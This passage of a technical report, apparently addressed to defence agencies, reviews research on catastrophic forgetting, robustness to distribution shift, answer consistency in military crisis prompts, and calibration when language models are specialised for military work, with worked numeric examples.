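- Final model: (75.35 + 52.31 + 61.00 + 86.35 + 42.19) / 5 = 63.44

General performance fell by 0.51 points on the shared tests, although the reported averages show a rise of 0.74. The fall is small and could be due to chance. The biggest change was a drop of 3.4 points on ARC. *SALUTE* is still fair evidence that a developer can add a lot of defence knowledge with little loss of general ability, but it doesn't show that the model became better in general.

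An agency would be more likely to compare the final model with Qwen3-8B, the general assistant that Qwen's own developers built on the same raw model. The defence model scores 8.7 points higher on the multiple-choice defence questions and 2.5 higher on the five general tests, but 5.4 lower on IFEval. The IFEval gap is not strictly forgetting, because the defence model never had Qwen's instruction training, but the practical effect is the same for a staff officer whose briefing note ignores the page limit.

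The project also trained versions with stages left out. The version that skipped continued pretraining but kept the two later stages scored 84.6% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 86.0% for the full version. The gap is about 14 questions out of 973, which chance could explain. Among versions without preference training, continued pretraining on the doctrine text made a larger difference, 4.8 points. Perhaps the model could learn much of what was in the documents from the fine-tuning answers, many of which came from the same doctrine.

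Preference training recovered most of the performance on general tests that the model had lost during fine-tuning. This may be due more to the data than to the training method, because 93% of the preference pairs were general, which in effect made the stage a large amount of replay.

### The French defence-adaptation study

A French project used more aggressive training, and its model lost more general ability. In *O_FT@EvalLLM2025*, Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues (2025) adapted Mistral-7B-Instruct to defence for a competition. The organisers supplied about 9,000 documents from the armed forces ministry's website, its internal files and Wikipedia. The team built six models, two of which differ only in whether continued pretraining came before fine-tuning.

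Continued pretraining raised the model's accuracy on factual defence questions from 6.8% to 10.3%, but lowered its scores on English MMLU from 53.3% to 48.1% and on English IFEval from 54.5% to 44.5%. A judge model's average mark for the summaries also fell, from 3.86 to 2.10 out of 5. The version that was only fine-tuned matched the original Mistral on English MMLU and beat it on English IFEval.

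Some of this damage affected the form of the answers. In early runs the model never stopped generating text, because a software library had failed to mark where each training document ended. The team fixed this, but the models with continued pretraining still tended to give overlong or repetitive answers, so their scores probably understate their knowledge.

Adding a small amount of general material to the training data restored the model's ability to follow instructions but recovered little of what it had lost on a knowledge test. The 5,891 general French instructions added to one recipe made up less than 5% of its fine-tuning examples. They raised the score on French IFEval, which tests instruction-following, from 41.3% to 53.6%, slightly above the original Mistral's 51.9%. The mark for summaries rose from 2.58 to 3.66. The score on French MMLU, the knowledge test, hardly moved, from 42.3%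 to 42.6%, and stayed well below the original 48.6%.

The raw model in *SALUTE* lost no accuracy on MMLU during continued pretraining (76.94 before, 76.96 after). The French team used a learning rate two and a half times as high, made three passes instead of one, and mixed in no general text at that stage. It also started with a model that already followed instructions and could therefore lose that skill. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and all except the starting model are choices about the training recipe.

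### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Reinforcement training seems to preserve old skills better than fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used each method to train a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new and old skills. As the new skill improved, scores on older tasks barely changed under reinforcement training but fell under fine-tuning, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

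Their explanation is that reinforcement training works on answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in wording A 60% of the time, correctly in wording B 10% of the time, and wrongly 30% of the time. Reinforcement training rewards both correct wordings, so in the ideal case they grow in proportion, to about 86% and 14%. If an expert's example uses wording B, fine-tuning on it pushes B towards 100%. Both models end up answering correctly every time, but the fine-tuned one has changed much more.

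KL divergence measures that change. One version averages log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new model gives. Here it is 0.36 (log(1/0.7)) for reinforcement training and 2.3 (log(1/0.1)) for fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues swapped the two models' roles in this formula and found that the resulting KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting on old tasks. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models.

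In the small network, where it was possible to work out which correct labels lay closest to the original model's predictions, fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement training did. The benefit therefore comes from the answers a model trains on. A developer might get some of it by having experts correct the model's own drafts instead of writing answers from scratch.

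Reinforcement training can reward a right answer only if the model sometimes produces it, a limit that matters for government material. A model that has never seen an unpublished acronym may guess its meaning wrong every time, and then there is nothing to reward. Prashant and colleagues note a similar weakness in related methods where the model learns from its own attempts. Such methods suit skills, like writing in the Army's format, better than new facts.

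Joshi, Srebro and Malach later disputed how much of reinforcement training's advantage is real. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), they repeated experiments from two other papers in which fine-tuning had caused severe forgetting. For tool use, lowering the learning rate and the number of examples per step reduced the score on the new task by 1.0 point, but the score on the old tasks fell by 9.3 points less. In another case, fine-tuning with better settings matched reinforcement training on the new task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere.

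They then chose settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change on old ones. With settings chosen this way, a 7-billion-weight model gained 34.6 points on chemistry questions and lost 1.4 on the old tasks. Choosing by the chemistry score alone gained another 2.2 points on chemistry but lost another 7.1 on the old tasks. A developer who looks only at the new task would choose those settings without seeing the extra loss.

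This does not fully answer *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the best trade-offs across many settings. Good settings were also not enough for one of the tasks Joshi and colleagues tried, American bar exam questions. Fine-tuning gained 23.3 points on that task but lost 9.9 elsewhere, and when the loss was limited to 3 points, it could gain only 7.3. Within the same limit, they gained 18.5 points with self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answer and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the expert's answer. Training on a model's own attempts does seem to help when the new task is hard to learn without much forgetting.

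### Forgetting in larger models

Larger models probably forget somewhat less, but size does not remove the problem. Marek and colleagues found that among models that had started from the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, but replay made a much bigger difference than size. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 published models with the versions their developers had trained them from, and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with slightly less in larger models.

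Harmon and colleagues counted individual questions that went from right to wrong, because an average can hide these losses. A model that scores 70 out of 100 before and after training may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others, and knowing a new fact about artillery doesn't make up for forgetting one about chemical burns. Lucky guesses also cause some answers to flip, so they subtracted an estimate of those changes. They also found that a wrong answer doesn't always mean lost knowledge. A model specialised for programming might answer a question about an American president and then continue with computer code, which made its answer hard to extract. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

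*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of larger models, found no consistent effect of size. It trained seven models, with between 4 billion and 80 billion weights, on legal and medical material, and measured many behaviours besides knowledge, including tool use, long conversations and willingness to answer. After legal training, the 80-billion-weight model scored 0.4% higher on a harder version of MMLU and 0.7% higher on IFEval, both standard tests, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Half of the fine-tuning examples were general, but this did not protect every skill. As in *SALUTE*, preference training did less harm than fine-tuning and could recover some of the losses.

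None of these studies covers the commercial models on GenAI.mil, whose weights outsiders cannot train.

### Whether forgetting is inherent

One argument that forgetting is inherent is that a model with no spare capacity has to overwrite something to learn more. Experiments on models that were not obviously full also support this view. Thede and colleagues tried several remedies and found none that worked everywhere. Methods that kept the whole model close to its starting point reduced forgetting only by giving up some of the new skill. The bar exam results show a similar trade-off.

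The evidence better supports the opposing view, that developers cause most forgetting through poor training recipes. FINCH and the chemistry and tool-use experiments each show that the same model can learn the same material almost as well while forgetting far less, so the larger loss was not necessary. The failures in *CapTrack* are weaker evidence than they seem, because Thede and colleagues used one fixed training configuration for every model without tuning it to each one.

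Still, the right training method depends on what the model has to learn. Joshi and colleagues got good results just by lowering the learning rate, but in the FINCH experiments a low learning rate left the model at 65.8% on the new facts, far short of 83.5%. The chemistry and tool-use tasks may mostly have sharpened skills the model already had, while the invented authors were entirely new to it. Marek and colleagues found that a lower learning rate needs proportionally more steps to learn the same amount, so training for a fixed number of passes may also stop too early, though a third pass helped only slightly in the experiments of Joshi and colleagues. An agency teaching a model unpublished facts is closer to the case of the invented authors, and will probably need replay or something like FINCH.

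A good recipe also requires the developer to test old skills during training. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign that would make these tests unnecessary, but neither the distance the weights had moved nor the loss on the new task separated the disastrous runs from the harmless ones. KL divergence might do better, if the pattern in *RL's Razor* holds for other models. A small set of tests can be enough. On each of three tasks, testing only general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests led Joshi and colleagues to the same settings as using all nine of their test categories.

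Those three tests might well have missed the damage to the 80-billion-weight legal model, which kept its general knowledge but got worse at its other languages. An intelligence agency that needs Russian or Dari would have to test the model in those languages, and preferably include them in the replay data.

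## Robustness: performance when inputs differ from the training data

A specialised model can keep all its general skills and still do badly in its own field if the inputs differ from its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. For example, a model specialised in supply reports lacks robustness if it cannot handle a report with two lines missing. If it gets worse at translating French, it has lost generality instead.

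Suppose a logistics officer gives the model a report and asks whether a battalion has enough fuel for tomorrow. The input can differ from the training data in four main ways.

| Kind of shift | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The officer writes "Class III" instead of "fuel" | Give the same answer |
| Degraded or incomplete input | Static has garbled the report, or a page is missing | Give the same answer if enough remains, and otherwise say what is missing |
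| Manipulation | An adversary has planted a second report with false figures | Point out the conflict and not simply adopt the false figures |
| New situation | Revised doctrine requires a larger reserve, or the adversary has started attacking fuel convoys | Change its answer if the new facts require it |

An evaluator needs a separate test for each kind of shift. For example, a model that answered "yes" to every question would be perfectly consistent when questions were reworded, but it would still answer "yes" after a change in doctrine made the correct answer "no".

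### How specialisation can reduce robustness

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection to it. Suppose every report from one station in an archive of old intelligence reports turned out to be true. The model can lower its training loss by rating reports as true when they carry that station's letterhead, instead of using the evidence in them, and training will not correct this because the archive contains no counterexample. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists cues such as particular words, the position of the answer in a passage, and writing style. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) adds sentence structure, which models can learn to associate with a subject area. Official documents probably contain many such cues because staff write them from templates.

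In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted false cues in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. One cue was a date in the correct answers to questions about a document. Another was that the correct answers to arithmetic problems lay between 1 and 5. They trained three Llama models, with 3 billion to 70 billion weights, by fine-tuning and by two kinds of preference training, then tested all 162 resulting versions on more varied questions.

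Accuracy often fell when the cue was more common, but in some cases it held steady or rose. Fine-tuning did better than preference training on most of the document questions (roughly 40–48% against 30–34%) but worse on arithmetic, so neither method is a general protection against shortcuts. The experiment compares 10% contamination with a higher level, and doesn't show how much harm the 10% did.

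Specialisation can also distort features, the intermediate quantities that a network computes from its input and uses to produce an answer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens in a very simple network. In an invented example of the effect, the right answer is always 2 × (a + b), and pretraining has already given the network the feature a + b. The network only has to learn the final multiplier, which starts at zero. In every training example, b happens to be 0.

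If the developer freezes the feature and trains only the multiplier, the multiplier reaches 2 and the network is right for any a and b. If the developer trains everything in very small steps, the multiplier and the weight on a grow together until they reach about 1.25 and 1.6. Their product is 2, so the network gets every training example right. But the weight on b is still 1, because b is always zero in training and so produces no gradient. The network therefore multiplies b by 1.25 instead of 2, and no test with b = 0 will reveal the mistake.

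Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in real image classifiers, on ten pairs of ordinary and shifted test sets. Training the whole network, rather than only the last layer, raised average accuracy on ordinary images from 83% to 85% but lowered it on shifted images from 66% to 59%. Training the last layer first and then the whole network beat training the whole network from the start by 1 percentage point on ordinary images and 10 on shifted ones.

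Language models probably suffer less from this problem. In the example, the feature changed because the multiplier started untrained and training had to change both. A developer who specialises a language model normally keeps its existing output layer, which already works well.

Memorised facts go out of date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) measured this with models pretrained on text from different years. A model trained on text from year s has loss L(s, t) on text from year t, so the extra loss from the mismatch is L(s, t) − L(t, t). This extra loss grew with the gap between the years, and grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older.

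General models also become outdated, and specialisation can at first make a model more current. But if an agency keeps using a specialised model after a rule is revised, the model may still apply the old rule because it learned that rule thoroughly. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which studies questions about changing law, describes a similar problem in medicine, where eight major models often gave outdated verdicts because older literature dominated their training data. Retrieval does not necessarily solve this. Earlier work cited in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy fell substantially on questions from 2020 to 2024, and kept falling even when the models could retrieve documents.

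### When fine-tuning helps and when it harms

Fine-tuning can make a model much less sensitive to how an instruction is worded. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned instruction-following Qwen3 models of three sizes to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each training run used one fixed instruction, and the test used ten other wordings of it. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model's ranking score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 (out of 1) depending on the wording, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 afterwards. The standard deviation across the ten scores, Choi's measure of sensitivity, fell by 54% to 71% in the models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights.

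The model with 8 billion weights was already stable, and its results were less clear. Its sensitivity fell from 0.013 to 0.009 after training with a short instruction and rose to 0.019 after training with a longer one. Neither change was distinguishable from chance, but the difference between the two was. The task also allowed only two answers, so it may be a poor guide to how an assistant would handle open questions from analysts.

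Medical models are a closer parallel to a specialised military model. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 general and medical models on 200 questions and 1,761 rewordings of them. On average, between 7% and 17% of the rewordings changed a model's answer. On the diagnosis questions, none of the seven matched pairs of general and medical models differed in this rate by more than chance would explain.

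In one of the pairs, accuracy was a poor guide to stability. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, a biomedical version of Qwen3-8B scored 72%, against 56% for the general version. But rewording changed whether the biomedical model answered correctly on 37% of the questions, compared with 32% for the general model. On the diagnosis questions, the biomedical model was more stable, at 18% against 28%. Each set had only about 100 questions, so chance could explain much of these gaps.

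Fine-tuning can also help with degraded inputs. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), the starting models lost an average of 78.2% of their score when the inputs were altered. They lost 12.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.2% after fine-tuning that included altered examples. *LANTERN* (2026) found that instruction-trained models coped with noisy inputs better than those without instruction training. An agency that starts from a model with good instruction training may already have much of this benefit, and should not expect the same gain from further specialisation.

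General models could be more robust to irrelevant sentences, which are common in intelligence reports. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) added one irrelevant sentence containing a medical term to each of a set of neurosurgery questions, and accuracy fell by up to 20.4%.

Manipulated inputs reduce accuracy more than reworded ones. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that false content in the prompt lowered the accuracy of small open models by 6.8 points on average, while putting the question in lay language lowered it by 1.8 points. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025), adding misleading context to medical questions reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 62.5% on ethics, communication and patient safety, the worst-affected category.

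Training can make a model less likely to follow some false claims but not others. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) tested raw and instruction-trained models on statements that contradicted what the models had learned. The instruction-trained models followed short, unsupported falsehoods much less often than the raw models did. But when the falsehood came in a coherent passage with apparent evidence, both kinds of model followed it 88% to 100% of the time.

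This combination is bad for a specialised military model. A competent adversary would plant a coherent false passage. A genuine amendment to doctrine may be a single line that replaces one number with another, and a model that relies on memory when a contradiction is terse might ignore it. This second risk is an inference, because the experiment used only false statements.

Fine-tuning is most often criticised for poor performance in new situations. In an experiment summarised in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), Chu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. After fine-tuning, the model did well on the versions it was trained on and poorly on altered ones. Reinforcement learning improved performance on both. A tool for government staff that was fine-tuned on last year's procedure could fail in the same way when the procedure changes.

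Later work attributes much of the problem to the training examples. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that, with suitable data, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could match or beat reinforcement training on altered tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, fine-tuning carries over to new problems if each method they require had a probability of at least 1/log K in the training answers, where K is the number of possible methods. With 1,000 methods, that is about 14%, though this is only a rough illustration because the theorem concerns the limit of large K. The result suggests that a handful of unusual cases in the training data may not be enough.

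Sometimes it is better not to fine-tune. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that for judging material from a field outside the training data, a large model with no extra training was preferable to one fine-tuned on other fields.

The largest experiment on changes in users is harder to interpret. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, fine-tuned 81 models on real prompts to a public chatbot, then tested them on prompts from later months, other user groups or other places. A judge model compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on prompts that matched the test prompts. Models tested on later months lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Those tested on other user groups or places lost about 88% and won no more than 2%.

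These figures show the advantage of matching training data. Seegmiller and Preum did not test the models before fine-tuning, so the results can't establish whether fine-tuning made any of them worse. The 88% may also overstate the advantage of matching data. Some heavy users sent nearly the same template repeatedly, so a model trained on matching data may have seen prompts very similar to those in the test.

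### Effective robustness

Models that score higher on ordinary inputs usually score higher on shifted inputs too. This makes it hard to tell whether a model is robust or simply good. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two by testing 204 image classifiers and fitting a trend to those that had no special robustness training. The trend, β, gives the shifted score to expect from a model with a given ordinary score. Then

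effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy).

A model on the trend has an effective robustness of zero. Taori and colleagues also defined relative robustness as the modified model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the original model's accuracy on the same data.

The two measures disagree in this invented example. A general model scores 75% on ordinary military questions and 58% on shifted ones, exactly as the trend predicts. Its specialised version scores 90% and 60%. The specialised model's relative robustness is +2 points because it scores 60% on shifted questions and the general model scores 58%. Its effective robustness is −10 points because the trend predicts 70% on shifted questions for a model that scores 90% on ordinary ones.

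An agency choosing between these two models today should start with the plain scores, which favour the specialised one. If a share s of the work involves shifted inputs, the specialised model leads by 15(1 − s) + 2s points. This is positive for every possible s, so the choice doesn't depend on how often unfamiliar inputs turn up. Rejecting the better model because it fell short of a prediction would be a mistake.

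The −10 figure is still useful, mainly to the developer. Other models with the same ordinary score do 10 points better on shifted inputs, so a different training method might close some of the gap. The figure is also useful to users, who will see the model get nine in ten answers right in normal conditions and may trust it too much when conditions change.

The agency should also break down the average score on shifted questions by type of shift. Suppose half the questions are rewordings and half describe a new adversary. The specialised model could score 80% on the rewordings and 40% on the new adversary, while the general model scores 62% and 54%. The averages are still 60% and 58%, but the general model is clearly better on the new adversary, which may matter most in a war. Whether that outweighs its lower scores elsewhere depends on how much harm errors in novel cases would cause. The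 average also covers only the shifts in the test. On inputs even less like the training data, a model whose score has already fallen by 30 points may fall further than one whose score has fallen by 17.

A serious practical obstacle to measuring effective robustness is that an evaluator has to test many models to fit a good trend. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) used more than 350 models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) reports that for some shifts the trend fails or even reverses, and that comparing models with different training data requires several ordinary test sets.

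That warning applies to specialised models. If the ordinary questions resemble a specialised model's training data, the resemblance accounts for part of the rise in its ordinary score, and a trend based on general models will overestimate its score on shifted questions. A trend based on other models with the same specialised training would be fairer, but few agencies will have enough of them, so most will have to rely on the plain scores, separated by kind of shift.

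### Inconsistent answers to military prompts

General models often give different advice when asked the same military question twice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five commercial models to advise a president during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. They collected 20 free-text answers at a time and used software to score how much each pair differed in meaning. Replacing words with synonyms typically gives a score of 0.08, and changing the meaning gives 0.37. They treated 0.25 or more as a real difference, and all five models scored above that.

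Some of this variation came from random sampling, which a user can largely eliminate by setting a model's "temperature" to zero. Shrivastava and colleagues did this for the four OpenAI models and gave each one 20 differently worded prompts with the same meaning. The answers became more consistent but still differed more than answers with the same meaning should. The software cannot determine whether two different plans are equally sound, so inconsistent answers here are not necessarily wrong.

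*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general models on 9,514 multiple-choice prompts built from 151 scenarios. Each model answered each prompt five times, with the options in a random order. On questions about escalation, models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

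Agreement across five runs is a demanding standard. A model that gives its usual answer 85% of the time will give it five times in a row only 44% of the time. Jensen and colleagues also left random sampling on, as many users would. Mixing nuclear and non-nuclear advice is harder to excuse, because those options are so different.

Some changes in the answers may have been appropriate, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. A model can also be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often (1.9% of its answers).

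None of the models in these two studies was specialised for military work. Training on doctrine might make advice more consistent by teaching a standard procedure, or might make a model react strongly to particular doctrinal phrases. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), another crisis simulation, cautions that its results do not directly predict how models fine-tuned for military use would behave. To see the effect, an agency would have to run the same prompts through its model before and after specialisation.

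### Building robustness tests

A paraphrase set gives each question in several wordings with the same meaning. The meaning needs careful checking, because software that compares words can rate "the bridge is passable" and "the bridge is not passable" as very similar. Alkaeed and colleagues had a model write ten versions of each question. They then used language models trained to judge whether one statement implies another, and kept a version only if it and the original implied each other. Judge models and a clinician reviewed the versions that were kept. Of the 2,000 versions, 1,761 passed both stages.

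The evaluator should report results for each type of rewording because an average can hide a weakness, as *Say It Another Way* (2025) also found. In the medical test, reframing the question and switching to lay language caused the most trouble, while expanding or shortening abbreviations caused little. Military models might well differ on abbreviations, since the need to handle them is much of the reason for specialising these models.

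Results can depend on the scoring method and the exact version of the model. On a product-search task, Choi found that fine-tuning seemed to increase sensitivity when the model wrote out its answer, but not when software compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers. Evaluators should therefore score answers in the form users will receive them. Compression stores a model's weights less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine. It raised the share of diagnosis questions that Llama 3.1 8B got sometimes right and sometimes wrong from 12% to 20%, but made no difference on the licensing-exam questions. An agency that plans to run a compressed model on a laptop should test the compressed version.

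To test performance on degraded inputs, the evaluator can take reports with known answers and delete lines, garble words or add irrelevant material. Some deletions should remove the fact that the answer depends on, so that the right response is to say that the fact is missing. The test should also include real damaged transcripts. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial image damage was at best a weak guide to robustness against natural changes, and the same could be true of text.

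The evaluator tests resistance to manipulation by putting a false document among the genuine ones and counting how often the model's answer changes to match it. *Rewired or Gated?* suggests using both bare assertions and well-supported passages. The test should also include genuine corrections to what the model has learned, because otherwise a model that ignored every contradiction would get a perfect score.

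Testing a model on new situations requires data that the developer has kept out of training. In a split by date, the developer trains on documents up to a certain day and the evaluator tests on later ones, with some questions whose answers changed when doctrine did. The test documents should be newer than the training data of both the specialised model and the general model, because the general model's data may include web pages about recent events. In a split by region or source, the developer leaves out an entire theatre, unit or collection system. Holding out random documents is not enough, because reports from one unit share templates and authors, so the test documents would closely resemble the training data.

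## Calibration: whether confidence matches the rate of correct answers

A model given unfamiliar inputs will make mistakes, but users can catch many of them if its confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. Specialisation can make answers more accurate while weakening this link between confidence and correctness. This is how more errors got through with the specialised model than with the general one in the 1,000-question example.

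### Where a confidence figure comes from

Evaluators can get a confidence figure from a language model in several ways, and the results often differ. The method that needs the least computation is to read the probabilities the model assigns to words. For a multiple-choice question, software looks up the probability of "A", "B", "C" and "D". For a free-text answer, it usually averages the log probabilities of all the words. This average measures how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. For example, when asked what a convoy carries, a model might split its probability evenly between "fuel" and "Class III" and appear unsure, even though both terms mean fuel.

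Another way to measure confidence is to ask the same question repeatedly, with random sampling switched on, and count how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten agree, the confidence is 80%. This works better for free text because software can group answers by meaning, but asking ten times takes ten times the computing power, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will have a measured confidence of 100%.

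The evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words. Users see this kind of confidence estimate most often, but the model generates it as text, like the rest of its answer. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) found that two general models mostly chose from a few high figures, such as 85%, 90% and 95%, and were overconfident.

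### Three measures and a worked example

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

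where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives 50% confidence to every answer scores 0.25.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) considers only the order of the confidence figures. The evaluator discards answers one at a time, least confident first, and averages the accuracy of what remains at each step. Then

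PRR = (model's average − random average) / (perfect average − random average),

where "random" discards answers in random order and "perfect" discards all the wrong ones first. A PRR of 1 means perfect ranking, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative figure means worse than chance.

In this invented example, three models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right.

| Invented model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | PRR |
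|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Mixed | 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The overconfident model's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Discarding the mixed model's answers from least to most confident leaves 72.9% right on average, compared with 60% in random order and 88.7% in perfect order. Its prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is its gain over random order divided by the gain from perfect order, or 12.9 / 28.7 = 0.45.

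The overconfident model has the worst ECE but the best ranking. If the office sends an analyst the least confident 40% of answers, she receives exactly the four wrong ones, but if it sends her every answer with confidence below 80%, she receives none. A model can be overconfident at every level and still rank its answers correctly. For example, it might be right 80% of the time when it reports 99% confidence and 40% of the time when it reports 90%.

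Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. An evaluator who tests the overconfident model on questions with known answers can write a conversion table that replaces 85% with a much lower figure. A conversion table can't fix the uniform model's ranking, because all its answers have the same confidence. Ranking therefore matters more for selective review, provided that someone resets the threshold after each round of training.

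### Why fine-tuning shifts confidence

Fine-tuning keeps raising the probability a model gives to the expected word long after the model has started giving the right answer. The training penalty is −log p, where p is that probability, so raising p from 60% to 99% still lowers the penalty.

Pretraining uses the same penalty but usually produces better calibration, because similar sentences continue in different ways. If "the convoy carried" is followed by "fuel" 70% of the time and "ammunition" 30% of the time, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives exactly those probabilities. In fine-tuning, each question normally has one answer, which the model may see several times, so the penalty is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 100%. Fine-tuning therefore rewards certainty equally on questions that experts dispute and questions they agree on.

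Familiar wording also raises confidence. Suppose a specialised model writes a 21-word sentence in standard Army format, giving 20 of the words a probability of 99% each and the grid reference 30%. Confidence calculated from the average log probability is about 94% per word, even though the grid reference, the only word that matters, is probably wrong. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found some evidence of this effect on a reading-comprehension test and a school mathematics test, where confidence was slightly higher for examples that resembled the training data.

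Preference training may add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work which found that the scoring models used in this training tend to give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are right.

The effect also depends on what the model already knows. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) found that training on familiar material quickly inflated confidence, while unfamiliar material produced better calibration. But deleting a quarter of the familiar examples improved calibration on one test and worsened it on another.

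### Experiments on confidence after fine-tuning

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (April 2026) reports the broadest experiment. It fine-tuned six models, with up to 14 billion weights, on translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics, and applied twelve confidence measures to each. After fine-tuning, results worsened in 112 of the 216 combinations and improved in the other 104; 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements were statistically significant. The study describes these as changes in calibration, but it measured them with PRR, so they are changes in how well confidence ranks answers.

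The even split probably results largely from how the study counts its measures. Some of the twelve rise when confidence falls. Entropy, for example, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible words, so high entropy means low confidence. The study acknowledges in its appendix that such measures produce mirror-image results, but it counts them without reversing their sign. For one small model on reading comprehension, the PRR of average word probability rose by 0.63 and that of average entropy fell by 0.64. The study counts these as one improvement and one deterioration, though both reflect much the same change.

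Average word probability is easier to interpret because it has the right sign. After fine-tuning, its ranking improved in 13 of the 18 pairings of model and task and worsened in five, four of them in mathematics. This comparison is generous to fine-tuning, since the models were often not attempting the task at all beforehand. Between the first and last passes through the training data, only two of the 216 differences were significant declines.

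So the study is weak evidence that fine-tuning usually damages ranking, but better evidence that confidence can rise while answers get worse. Between the first pass and the end of training, this happened to 51% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on reading comprehension, while the reverse happened to 12%. The study also fine-tuned six models on questions about common misconceptions and tested whether average word probability could separate right answers from wrong ones. After fine-tuning, the models' AUC was between 0.47 and 0.64. AUC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An office that used average word probability to choose which answers to review would catch few errors.

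In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested calibration in the stricter sense by comparing the raw and instruction-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. They used the probabilities each model assigned to the four answer options. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 for the raw models and 0.193 for the instruction-trained ones, more than three times as high. It rose to 0.220 when the prompt used the standard chat format, as ordinary users' prompts do. The paper reports these increases as 13.1% and 2.7%, but they are percentage points. Instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 points, and the chat format raised it by about another point.

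The size of the effect varied widely. With the chat format, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smallest Gemma model. An agency that starts from a general assistant will therefore inherit some miscalibration, and it should compare its specialised model with that assistant to see how much the military training added.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, depending on how confidence was measured. This suggests that pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right would be an easy precaution. The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit, because it tested all four options for each question, so three quarters of the model's "own" answers were wrong ones inserted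 by the experimenters.

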